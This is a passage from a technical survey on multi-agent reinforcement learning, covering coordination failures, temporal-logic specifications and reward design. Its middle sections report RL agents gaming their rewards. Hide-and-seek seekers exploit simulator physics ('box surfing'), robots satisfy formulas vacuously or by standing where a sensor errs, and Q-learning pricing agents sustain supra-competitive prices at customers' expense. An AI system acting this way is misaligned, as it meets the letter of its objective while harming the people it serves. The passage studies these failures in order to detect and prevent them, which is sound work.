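The sum is over agent i's possible actions a′. If no other action by the agent would have changed the result, the two terms are equal and the agent gets no credit. This separates idle agents from useful ones, but it does not remove relative overgeneralisation. Suppose both agents in the climbing game are still choosing at random, and agent 1 plays a while agent 2 plays b. The payoff is −30 and agent 1's average against b is −7.67, so agent 1 gets a credit of −22.3 for playing a, which is its half of the best pair.

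### Discounting bad outcomes

If bad results mostly come from partners' mistakes, an agent can give them less weight. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, uses two step sizes. Let δ be the difference between the new evidence and the current estimate Q. Then

Q ← Q + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q ← Q + βδ if δ < 0,

with β smaller than α. The table shows where agent 1's estimates in the climbing game level off against a randomly acting partner, assuming small steps. In the last two columns the pair (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7.

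| Agent 1's action | β = α | β = α/10 | β = α/10, random payoff | β = α/100, random payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| b | −5.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
| c | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Discounting bad results by a factor of ten makes the estimate for *a* higher than the one for *b*. But when payoffs are random, too much optimism is also a mistake. With a factor of 100, the estimate for *b* rises towards the lucky payoff of 14 and overtakes the one for *a*.

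Experiments show the same trade-off. Distributed Q-learning is fully optimistic and never lowers an estimate. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, it always found the optimum of the ordinary climbing game, but did so in only 7 per cent of trials when some of the payoffs were random. Hysteretic learning's success rate fell from 100 to 82 per cent, and to zero when all the payoffs were random. Optimistic agents may also keep doing things that hurt the team. In a pursuit game, two predators were penalised whenever they collided or one attacked without support. Over the last 1,000 test runs, distributed Q-learning collected 6,109 penalties, hysteretic learning 3,333 and ordinary Q-learning 2,325, though ordinary Q-learning also caught the fewest prey. The collisions among these would violate a specification that includes "never collide".

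Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent whenever the agent uses that action. A result worse than the current estimate changes the estimate only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where T is the temperature and θ sets how lenient the agent is. With θ = 1, the agent learns from about 2 per cent of these worse results at first, 22 per cent after 500 uses of the action and 95 per cent after 1,000. By then its partners should be making fewer mistakes, so an average that includes bad results is more useful.

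The method ranked in the top group more often than any of the six alternatives Wei and Luke tested, and they consider it easy to tune because θ is usually the only setting that matters. But their best θ for the climbing game was 10 million with fixed payoffs and 10 with fully random ones, so a designer needs some idea of how random the task is. In *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu and Amato (2020) are less favourable about the neural-network versions, finding lenient learning hard to tune for new environments and the gains from both approaches limited. The underlying difficulty is that an agent that sees only its own actions and the reward cannot easily tell a lucky payoff from successful cooperation.

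Q-learning with neural networks already tends to overestimate values, and optimistic updates make this worse, as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. They instead applied optimism to policy gradients by modifying MAPPO, the version of PPO with a centralised value estimate. Their method still makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, but no longer makes it less likely when it turns out worse. The method reached the optimum in their matrix games, beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Zhao and colleagues left random rewards, the known weakness of optimism, for later work.

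### Factored values and centralised critics

Central training offers another approach, which is to learn the value of joint actions directly. The agents still have to act separately afterwards, so the joint value must take a form that each agent can maximise by itself. Value decomposition networks (VDN) write it as a sum of one term per agent. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

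∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

If every agent then picks the action with its own highest value, the joint action also maximises Q_tot.

The climbing game does not fit this form. Agent 1 should rank a above b when its partner plays a, and b above a when its partner plays b, but QMIX's condition requires the same ranking in both cases. A sum is even more restrictive. The least-squares fit of a sum to the nine payoffs, weighted equally, gives the best pair (a, a) a value of −9.2 and (c, c) a value of 8.8, so agents that act on it choose (c, c), whose actual payoff is 5.

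Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX's restriction can prevent it from learning an optimal policy, and cite work showing that more random exploration makes this worse. MAVEN, an extension of QMIX, has the agents share a randomly chosen signal at the start of each episode to coordinate their exploration, but they must communicate at the first step. QTRAN, another extension, can represent many more payoffs, but it is difficult to optimise and did poorly in the StarCraft battles where QMIX did well.

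QMIX's success in the StarCraft scenarios is little evidence of how it would do on the climbing problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO, like many factored methods, is prone to relative overgeneralisation in principle, but that the StarCraft scenarios do not seem to cause it. They suggest that a battle spread over many steps breaks a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

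A centralised critic, such as MAPPO's value estimate, need not be a sum or monotonic combination of the agents' individual values. Its estimates can be accurate and still not help, because they are correctly low for an action that does badly against the partner's current action. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned the payoff of every pair of actions. These agents did little better than independent learners, because they still weighed each action by how often the partner was currently playing each reply. Zhao and colleagues report the same weakness in modern policy-gradient methods, including MAPPO, which settle on low-value solutions in simple matrix games.

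### Optimism or caution

Recent papers still treat the problem as open. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the climbing game as an example of a task where naive exploration easily leads to a poor equilibrium, and according to *QSIM* (2026), many algorithms fail to stabilise at the game's optimum or retreat to safer play. Optimism still has support from *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports that its optimistic actor-critic methods, which combine a learned policy with a learned value estimate, coordinate more reliably than risk-neutral methods and earlier optimistic ones. Each paper presents its own method, so together they do not rank the remedies.

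Qu and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They train agents to be averse to the risk that a partner will deviate, and argue that in collaborative games this can lead to better outcomes than a Nash equilibrium, with little or no free-riding. Which approach is better depends partly on who the partners will be. Two agents that train together and stay together can learn to rely on each other, and optimism helps them reach the payoff of 11. An agent that works with strangers may have good reason to choose c, which earns 1.67 on average against a random partner, while a earns −6.33.

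### What a shared specification changes

Relative overgeneralisation does not need negative payoffs, so it can still occur when the objective is a formula, which has no penalty of −30. Wei and Luke give an example in which every payoff lies between 0 and 10. If we divide the payoffs by ten, we can treat them as the probabilities that two robots satisfy "the parcel eventually arrives". Action a is to lift the parcel, and b and c are two ways of dragging it.

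| | Robot 2 plays a | Robot 2 plays b | Robot 2 plays c | Robot 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 plays a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Robot 1 plays b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Robot 1 plays c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.43 |

If only one robot lifts, the parcel tips over and never arrives, so lifting looks like the worst action when the partner acts at random. The robots therefore settle on (c, c), with a satisfaction probability of 0.7, although lifting together would always succeed. Replacing the shared reward with a shared satisfaction probability does not help, because one partner's error still ruins the outcome.

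Stating the objective as a temporal-logic formula makes the result easier to judge, because the probability of satisfying the formula cannot exceed 1. A team that reaches 0.7 is at most 0.3 below the best possible result, whereas a return of 7 does not show whether 11 was possible. A poor joint policy is not the only possible cause of a probability below 1. There may be no policy that always succeeds in the environment, or the tasks may be badly divided among the agents. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks the division of tasks by comparing teams' success probabilities under random and optimal assignments.

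A stricter specification can remove this trap. If the designer adds "the parcel never scrapes the floor", dragging always fails and only (a, a) succeeds. Lifting then averages 0.33 with a random partner, and the other actions average 0. However, two robots that both drag are still at an equilibrium, now with satisfaction probability 0, because neither can succeed by lifting alone. They also get no signal until both happen to lift, which has a 1 in 9 chance per attempt if they choose at random. If ten robots must all lift, the chance is 1 in 59,049, which is one reason researchers use reward machines to reward a team for intermediate progress.

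## Checking whether agents have learned behaviour nobody wanted

Agents can settle on a stable joint policy that produces a result nobody wanted, and this has three common causes. The agents' interests may conflict, so that each maximises its own reward and all of them end up worse off. Their interests may align against somebody outside the game, such as a customer. Or the reward may omit something the designer cares about, which gives the agents no reason to respect it. Low exploitability does not rule out any of these problems, because each can occur at a Nash equilibrium. The corridor robots, for example, were at an equilibrium when they collided for a penalty of 1.

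### Conflict over shared resources

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which two agents would both gain from restraint but each has a reason to abandon it. Let R be the return each agent gets when both cooperate, and P the return when both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma when

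R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation the better outcome. The last one gives agents a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear that the other agent will defect (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, for example with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. In a Markov game an agent cooperates or defects through many small actions, so Leibo and colleagues had to classify whole policies by how the agents behaved.

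In the Gathering game, two players collect apples on a grid. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Hitting someone earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied the regrowth and removal times and trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners for 40 million steps. They measured aggression by how often the players fired while both were in the game.

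Players became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, though where the firing rate changed later, it nearly always rose.

Scarcity can give a player a reason to remove a rival, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every 5 steps and needs 10 steps to hit a rival twice, which removes the rival for 100 steps. If a new apple appears every 10 steps, two players get 5 each in 100 steps, while a player alone gets 10. The player therefore gains 5 apples by removing the rival and misses about half an apple while attacking. If a new apple appears every 2 steps, both players can already pick at full speed, so the player gains nothing by removing the rival and misses 2 apples while attacking.

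To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies learned where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones learned where they were scarce, and played them against each other in every combination. The average returns gave R, P, S and T for each setting. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. P exceeds S because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none.

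In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. A bigger bonus for joint captures, or a wider radius, led to more joint captures.

Changing the learners had less obvious effects. With larger neural networks, agents fought more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks learning difficult behaviour more easily. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Agents that discounted the future less also defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because hitting a rival brings a benefit only later. These were small networks in two-player games, so the results don't show how larger systems will behave.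 But they are a reason to repeat the tests after changing a model's size or discount factor, even if the earlier agents behaved peacefully.

Patience can have the opposite effect where a resource can run out. Suppose n agents share an orchard of 100 apples, and whatever they leave at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to 100. If they take 50 between them each season, the harvest lasts forever, and each agent's return is (50/n)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per season. An agent that takes everything the others leave gets 50 + 50/n once and nothing afterwards. As long as the others hold back, holding back pays better if

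γ > n/(n + 1).

Restraint is an equilibrium for two agents only if the discount factor γ is above 0.67, and for ten agents only if it is above 0.91. Even then, stripping the orchard is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose neighbours are about to do so does best to join in. Leibo and colleagues suggested studying renewable resources in this way. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games that DeepMind released in 2021, includes orchards where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby.

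### Coordination at the customer's expense

In the game Gathering, a designer would want the agents to cooperate. Competing sellers can face the same kind of payoffs, but if they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which Q-learning sets the prices of two firms. Each firm sells one product, which costs 1 to make. Firm i has quality aᵢ and charges pᵢ, and its share of the customers is

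qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [ Σ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ].

The sum covers both firms, the term with a₀ stands for customers who buy neither product, and μ measures how different the products are. The main experiment used aᵢ = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. The firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. With these settings the competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is 1.925. The formula gives these profits per 100 customers, with firm 1's profit first:

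| | Firm 2 charges 1.473 | Firm 2 charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 1.473 | 22.3, 22.3 | 36.8, 11.8 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.925 | 11.8, 36.8 | 33.7, 33.7 |

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma between the two firms but omits the effect on customers. When both firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the share of customers who buy anything falls from 94 to 73 per cent, and those who still buy pay 31 per cent more.

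In each period, both firms choose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each firm's state consists of the two prices from the previous period, so it has 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. The firms start by choosing at random and explore less and less as time passes. A session ends when neither firm's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions. Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain

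Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, Δ lay between 0.70 and 0.90. In the experiment they examined most closely it was 0.85, which is about 32 per 100 customers instead of 22. With three firms it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

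High prices alone do not establish that the firms are colluding, since firms that learn badly may also overcharge. Economists look for a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. In this market, a firm could undercut the monopoly price by charging about 1.66, which would raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 for one period. If the rival then charged the competitive price forever, the firm could earn at most 22.3 per period, and undercutting would lose money at any discount factor above (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from the main experiment's 0.95 to 0.35, Δ dropped to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could arise because the competitive price is not exactly on the list of 15. Firms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish undercutting, also came close to competitive pricing.

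The forced-deviation test measures the punishment more directly. The researchers let both firms reach their long-run prices, made one of them undercut for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. The other firm typically responded by cutting its price by 13 per cent, from the common price of 1.78 to about 1.54. The price war usually ended after five to seven periods, and the undercutting firm lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both firms' prices fell even lower before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further fall makes sense as punishment but would be difficult to explain if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

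### The dispute over the mechanism

One objection is that the learning takes too long to matter. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, the firms needed 850,000 periods on average to converge. At one price change an hour, that is 97 years, and at one a minute it is about 590 days. The best-known critique is *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel. In their 2022 working paper, they saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the version published in June 2026, they conclude that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues concede that the timescale is an open question, but point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete.

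Other critics think that the firms stop exploring before they have learned how profitable undercutting is. Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. If a firm tried a low price while its rival was also pricing low, its estimate for that price can stay too low after the rival raises its price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can persist forever without any punishment. It also gives a lower bound on the probability of this happening, and the bound rises as exploration falls. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites work in which Q-learners that kept exploring enough did not collude.

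How agents learn also affects prices. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets of language models, Asker and colleagues found that prices could become competitive or not depending on whether the algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that high prices can arise even when firms explore independently. The firms repeatedly fit an incorrect model of demand and choose the best price under it, and their prices start to move together.

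In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso challenged the forced-deviation test. They reproduced both the high prices and the price war, then examined the policies with learning switched off. They concluded that the return to high prices does not show that the firms are punishing a deviation, because prices would also return for other reasons. One of Calvano and colleagues' results fits this reading. In 92 per cent of their sessions, the firms returned to their long-run prices from every possible starting pair of prices, including pairs that did not result from one firm undercutting the other.

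Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that high prices survive because the firms never try to undercut, even though undercutting would be profitable. This is hard to reconcile with a calculation by Calvano and colleagues, who worked out the best reply to each rival's frozen strategy and found that in about half the sessions both firms were already playing it. On average, the firms lost only 0.2 per cent of their payoff by not playing the best reply. Freezing the rival's strategy leaves a single-agent problem with 225 states, so other researchers can check this result exactly.

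It is therefore well established that prices in simulation are high, but it is unclear why. Customers pay the same whatever the reason, but a regulator who looks only for punishment would miss high prices that had locked in without it. It is also unclear how well the simulations describe real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. There is field evidence on pricing software in general, though. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not when only one did.

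### Requirements missing from the reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders get 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. For the first 40 per cent of each episode the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. Players can move objects and lock them in place, but they earn no points for doing so.

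After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in by ramp, and by about 110 million the hiders had begun locking the ramps at the edge of the play area in advance. By 380 million, the seekers had found a way round this defence, although the researchers had expected no further development. A seeker would take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and ride it across to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

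This "box surfing" earns the same reward as any other way of finding the hiders, including those the researchers had hoped to see. Packt Hub, a trade publication, reports that hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The researchers had addressed one problem by deducting 10 points from players who went too far outside the play area. Without such a penalty, according to Packt Hub, hiders would occasionally pick up a box and run away with it endlessly.

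Competition makes omissions more likely to matter, because each successful defence gives the other team a reason to look for a new strategy. It also makes them hard to spot in the returns. The hiders' return kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the players moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Surfing appeared in these figures only as a slight rise in box movement. A tester who stopped after 110 million episodes would have seen no surfing.

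Agents may also gain directly from ignoring a requirement that the designer left out of the reward. *SAT-MARL*, by Ritz, Phan and colleagues, simulates a factory where agents carry items between machines and should freeze during an emergency signal, although the simulator lets them keep working. If each step deducts 0.1 points and ignoring the signal carries no penalty, an agent that freezes for five steps loses 0.5 points. The paper therefore adds a penalty of 1 point for each violation. Leaving out a penalty for using the wrong machine is less serious, because the machine leaves the item unchanged and the agent gains nothing.

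### Finding the cause and writing the missing formula

A tester can find out whether a conflict is responsible by repeating Leibo and colleagues' procedure, which is to collect restrained and aggressive policies, play every combination and check whether the payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma. If they do, the agents themselves are worse off than they could be. A formula for restraint is easy to write when the harmful act has a label. If h means "a player has been hit", G ¬h rules out the fighting in Gathering, and if e means "the orchard is empty", G ¬e rules out emptying the orchard. Including these formulas in a team's shared objective gives every agent a reason to comply. But if each player's specification is to collect more than half of the apples, at most one can succeed in any run, and the players remain opponents, like the pursuer and the evader at the two doors.

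When agents may be coordinating against someone else, the test has to include the outcome for that person. For prices, this means comparing them with the competitive level, as Δ does, so a regulator would need to know the firms' costs. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a price of 1.85 is close to the monopoly price if a product costs 1 to make, but it is the competitive price if the product costs about 1.44. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which an audit missed high prices for this reason. Forced deviations and best replies can then help show how the agents sustain the outcome. Another check is to pair the agents with unfamiliar partners, since *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which colluding algorithms priced competitively when they met opponents they had not trained with.

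A formula such as G ¬k, where k is true whenever a price exceeds 1.6, can cap the price, but the designer must already know what a fair cap would be. Prohibiting the punishment is much harder. Let u mean that firm B has just undercut and v that firm A has just cut its price. The formula G (u → X ¬v) forbids A from answering an undercut with a price cut at the next step, but it would also forbid ordinary competition, in which firms match each other's prices. The formula is also true of every run in which nobody undercuts, so two firms that hold a monopoly price throughout satisfy it. Such a run contains no evidence of whether a deviation would be punished. Adalat and colleagues estimate from runs how often the agents meet their formulas, and search separately for profitable deviations.

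An outsider can also lose under their definition of a solution. The definition requires one chosen agent to reach its target probability at an equilibrium, but the other agents need not reach theirs. An agent with no objective of its own gets a formula that is always true. Customers who are not agents have no formula unless the designer writes one for them.

Returns are little help in detecting that the reward omits a requirement, so a tester has to look at recorded runs and at quantities that the reward does not include. If the tester suspects that a strategy depends on a flaw in the simulator, correcting the flaw and retraining shows whether it does. The missing requirement is often a simple safety property. If r means that a player is moving a box while standing on it, G ¬r excludes box surfing. In the factory, if s means that the emergency signal is present and f means that all agents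 are still, G (s → X f) requires the agents to stop by the step after the signal appears. Ritz and colleagues could have written that formula before training because they already knew about the signal, whereas Baker and colleagues had no label for riding a box until they saw the seekers do it.

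## Writing the specification and turning it into a reward

Once designers know what the agents must do or avoid, they have to write it as a formula and turn the formula into a reward. Mistakes at either step are easy to miss, because testers usually measure the agents' success against that same formula.

### Choosing a language

LTL suits requirements that never end, such as a patrol, and LTLf suits tasks with a time limit. SPECTRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, is a smaller language for robot tasks. In the version that Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) use in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, it has four constructions:

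- achieve p: the run reaches a state where p is true.
- φ ensuring p: the run satisfies φ, and p is true throughout.
- φ₁; φ₂: the run satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

With n as a label for "no collision", the corridor specification becomes

((achieve a; achieve b) or (achieve b; achieve a)) ensuring n.

SPECTRL cannot join two tasks with "and", so the designer has to list both orders of crossing. Five robots would require 120 sequences, unless one label records that all of them are across. In return, a SPECTRL task is easy to divide into subtasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues turn the task into a graph of intermediate goals whose size grows only in proportion to the length of the specification.

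Signal temporal logic is for measured quantities. Each of its labels compares a number with a threshold, such as "the gap between the robots is at least 0.5 metres", and its operators carry time windows, such as "within 20 seconds" (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). It also gives each run a score for how far it satisfies or violates the formula.

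Designers can also skip the formula and draw a reward machine by hand, attaching a reward to each move between its states. Manganaris and colleagues note that automata over infinite runs can express more than LTL can. For example, LTL cannot express the requirement that a robot must report at every second step and may do as it likes in between. But a designer who builds a reward machine by hand is again choosing numbers, as with the points in the corridor.

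The next choice is between one formula for the team and one for each agent. *Logic-based Task Representation and Reward Shaping in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi, 2025) uses a single team formula because dividing a task among robots is difficult and requires many assumptions. In the corridor, separate formulas would be F a ∧ G ¬c for robot A and F b ∧ G ¬c for robot B. If A crosses and then permanently blocks B, the run satisfies A's own formula but violates the shared one.

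Separate formulas can also contradict each other. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, four cars meet at an intersection. The black car must cross before the green and orange cars, but each of those must cross before the black car, so no run satisfies all four specifications. If the designer had joined the specifications into one formula, a program could have detected the contradiction before training.

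Finally, the designer can ask for the highest possible satisfaction probability or set a threshold. Adalat and colleagues write P≥0.9[φ] for the requirement that φ hold with probability at least 0.9. They also allow upper limits, for which the agent's payoff is 1 − p instead of p, where p is the satisfaction probability. With a threshold, the designer knows when a result is good enough, but the threshold may be impossible to meet. In one of their pursuit games, a guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3. They calculated that the guard's probability is at most about 0.18 whenever neither player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating, so more training cannot meet the threshold under that condition.

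### Errors in formulas and labels

Robots can satisfy "never collide" by never leaving their bays. The usual measurements look perfect, with a satisfaction probability of 1 and an exploitability of 0, so somebody has to watch a run to notice the problem.

A conditional requirement has a similar weakness. Suppose r means that B has pressed a button to request the corridor, and y that A has moved aside. The formula G (r → F y) requires A to eventually move aside after every request, but it is also true if B never makes one. A can therefore learn to satisfy the formula by parking in front of the button so that B can't press it. A tester can guard against this by counting how often r occurs in recorded runs.

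Some formulas don't mean what their author intended. Doshi describes a warehouse robot that must collect an object before delivering it, and writes the ordering as G (pick → drop), where pick is true when the robot is in the pick-up region and drop is true when it is in the drop-off region. In standard LTL, this requires the robot to be in the drop-off region whenever it is in the pick-up region. The full specification also requires the robot to visit the pick-up region, so no run can satisfy it if the two regions do not overlap. The ordering Doshi describes is (¬drop) U pick.

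Missing brackets can instead make a formula too easy to satisfy. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must stay out of a conference room while the room is busy, and write the requirement as G busy → ¬inside. By the usual convention, G applies only to the label that follows it. The formula then means that if the room is busy at every step, the robot is not inside at the start, so any run in which the room is free at least once satisfies it. The intended formula is G (busy → ¬inside).

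A formula can also be correct but weaker than its name suggests. Adalat and colleagues use a game in which two players choose 20 times between hunting a stag together and hunting a hare alone. The objective they call "Sustained Stag" is

F (both_stag ∧ X (both_stag ∧ G ¬unmirrored)),

where both_stag means that both have just hunted the stag and unmirrored that they have just chosen differently. As they point out, it allows the players to hunt hares from then on, provided they both do so. It also allows them to fail to cooperate for 18 rounds and hunt the stag in the last two.

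Designers can catch many such errors before training by writing down a few runs that should pass and a few that should fail, and checking the formula against each.

Labels need checking too, because the labelling function can make mistakes. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes this function as a classifier that decides which basic facts are true in each state. Suppose a camera decides whether A has reached the far bay, and glare at one spot in the corridor makes it wrongly report success on 2 per cent of steps. If the errors are independent, a robot that stands there for 20 steps satisfies F a in 33 per cent of runs without crossing. A robot that has not yet learned to cross gets more reward by standing in the glare than anywhere else. A single false positive is enough to satisfy an "eventually" objective, while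 under "never collide" robots may learn to collide where the sensor does not detect it.

### The corridor as an automaton

The automaton that tracks a formula reads the labels at each step and remembers only what matters to that formula. Suppose the corridor simulator stores only the robots' current positions, so that a is true only while A is in its far bay, and b only while B is in its far bay. The automaton for F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c has to remember who has already crossed, and needs five states:

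| Current state | Reads a only | Reads b only | Reads a and b | Reads none | Reads c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither crossed | Only A | Only B | Both | Neither crossed | Failed |
| Only A | Only A | Both | Both | Only A | Failed |
| Only B | Both | Only B | Both | Only B | Failed |
| Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The automaton starts in "Neither crossed" and accepts the run if it is in "Both" when the episode ends. If A goes first, the automaton moves to "Only A" at step 5 and to "Both" at step 10. If the robots collide at step 3, the automaton moves to "Failed" and stays there, even though both robots are across by step 11.

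A collision after both robots have crossed still leads from "Both" to "Failed". If the program ended each run as soon as both robots had crossed, "never collide" would cover only the steps up to that point.

Existing tools build such automata automatically. The time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Adalat and colleagues report that typical objectives are simple enough for the construction to take milliseconds.

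### The product game

The best action in the corridor can depend on what has already happened. Suppose A is in its starting bay. If A hasn't crossed yet, it needs to, but if it has crossed and driven back, it should stay out of B's way. The robots' positions are the same in both cases, so a policy based on positions alone can't distinguish them. The best action can also depend on the time, because step 15 is the last step at which a robot in its starting bay can still cross before the episode ends at step 20.

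In the product game that Adalat and colleagues define, a state therefore has three parts: the state s of the original game, the state m of every agent's automaton, and the number t of steps taken. At each step the original game determines the next s, the automata read its labels, and t rises by 1. The agents receive no reward until the episode ends. Then an agent that wants its formula to hold gets

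R = 1 if its automaton accepts the run, and R = 0 otherwise.

The expected value of R is 1 × Pr(accepted) + 0 × Pr(rejected), which is the satisfaction probability. An algorithm that maximises expected reward therefore maximises the satisfaction probability. The coin-tossing corridor robots, for example, earn 0.5 on average.

Adalat and colleagues prove that, for policies that depend on s, m and t, the translation also preserves what each agent can gain by deviating, so it neither creates nor removes equilibria. An agent with such a policy can respond to another agent's past action only if the state still shows it. The pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues studied could punish a price cut because their state included the previous period's prices.

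The product game grows quickly as agents are added. Each corridor robot has six possible positions, and an automaton for its own formula has three states: not yet crossed, crossed, and failed. A collision fails all the robots at once, so with n robots only 2ⁿ + 1 of the 3ⁿ combinations of automaton states can occur. Leaving out any extra states for the safety routine, the sizes are at most:

| Robots | Combinations of positions | Automaton combinations that can occur | Product states over 20 steps |
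|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 5 | 3,780 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 33 | 5.4 million |
| 10 | 60 million | 1,025 | 1.3 trillion |

One shared formula does not avoid this growth, because its automaton must also track which of the n robots have crossed and so has 2ⁿ + 1 states.

Most algorithms never build the whole product. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) updates the automaton alongside the simulator, so the program only handles combinations that occur in a run. Adalat and colleagues add the automaton's state to each agent's observation and let a neural network generalise across similar states. They also tried Nash-Q learning, which stores a separate value for every product state and joint action. It finished on only one of their eight tasks and was still running on the others after 96 hours.

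### What discounting does to a formula

Most learning algorithms discount later rewards, which can change the agents' objective. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, however, the discounted return is γᴴ times the satisfaction probability. This factor is the same for every joint policy, so discounting doesn't change the ranking of joint policies or the equilibria.

But discounting also shrinks the gains from deviating. Adalat and colleagues' coin-collecting game lasts 256 steps. With γ = 0.99, even certain success would give a return of only 0.076, and an agent that raised its satisfaction probability by 0.05 would add 0.004 to its return. A tester who looks for gains in the discounted return could easily mistake a joint policy that allows such a deviation for an equilibrium.

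If episodes can end early, discounting also changes the ranking. Suppose a run ends when the robots succeed, and compare two joint policies with γ = 0.99:

| Joint policy | Satisfaction probability | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at step 1 in 90 per cent of runs, otherwise fails | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |
| Always succeeds, at step 20 | 1 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 |

The algorithm prefers the policy that fails one run in ten because discounting in effect penalises taking longer, which the original formula did not.

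Adalat and colleagues bound the error. If p is the satisfaction probability and no episode lasts longer than H steps, then

γᴴ p ≤ discounted return ≤ p.

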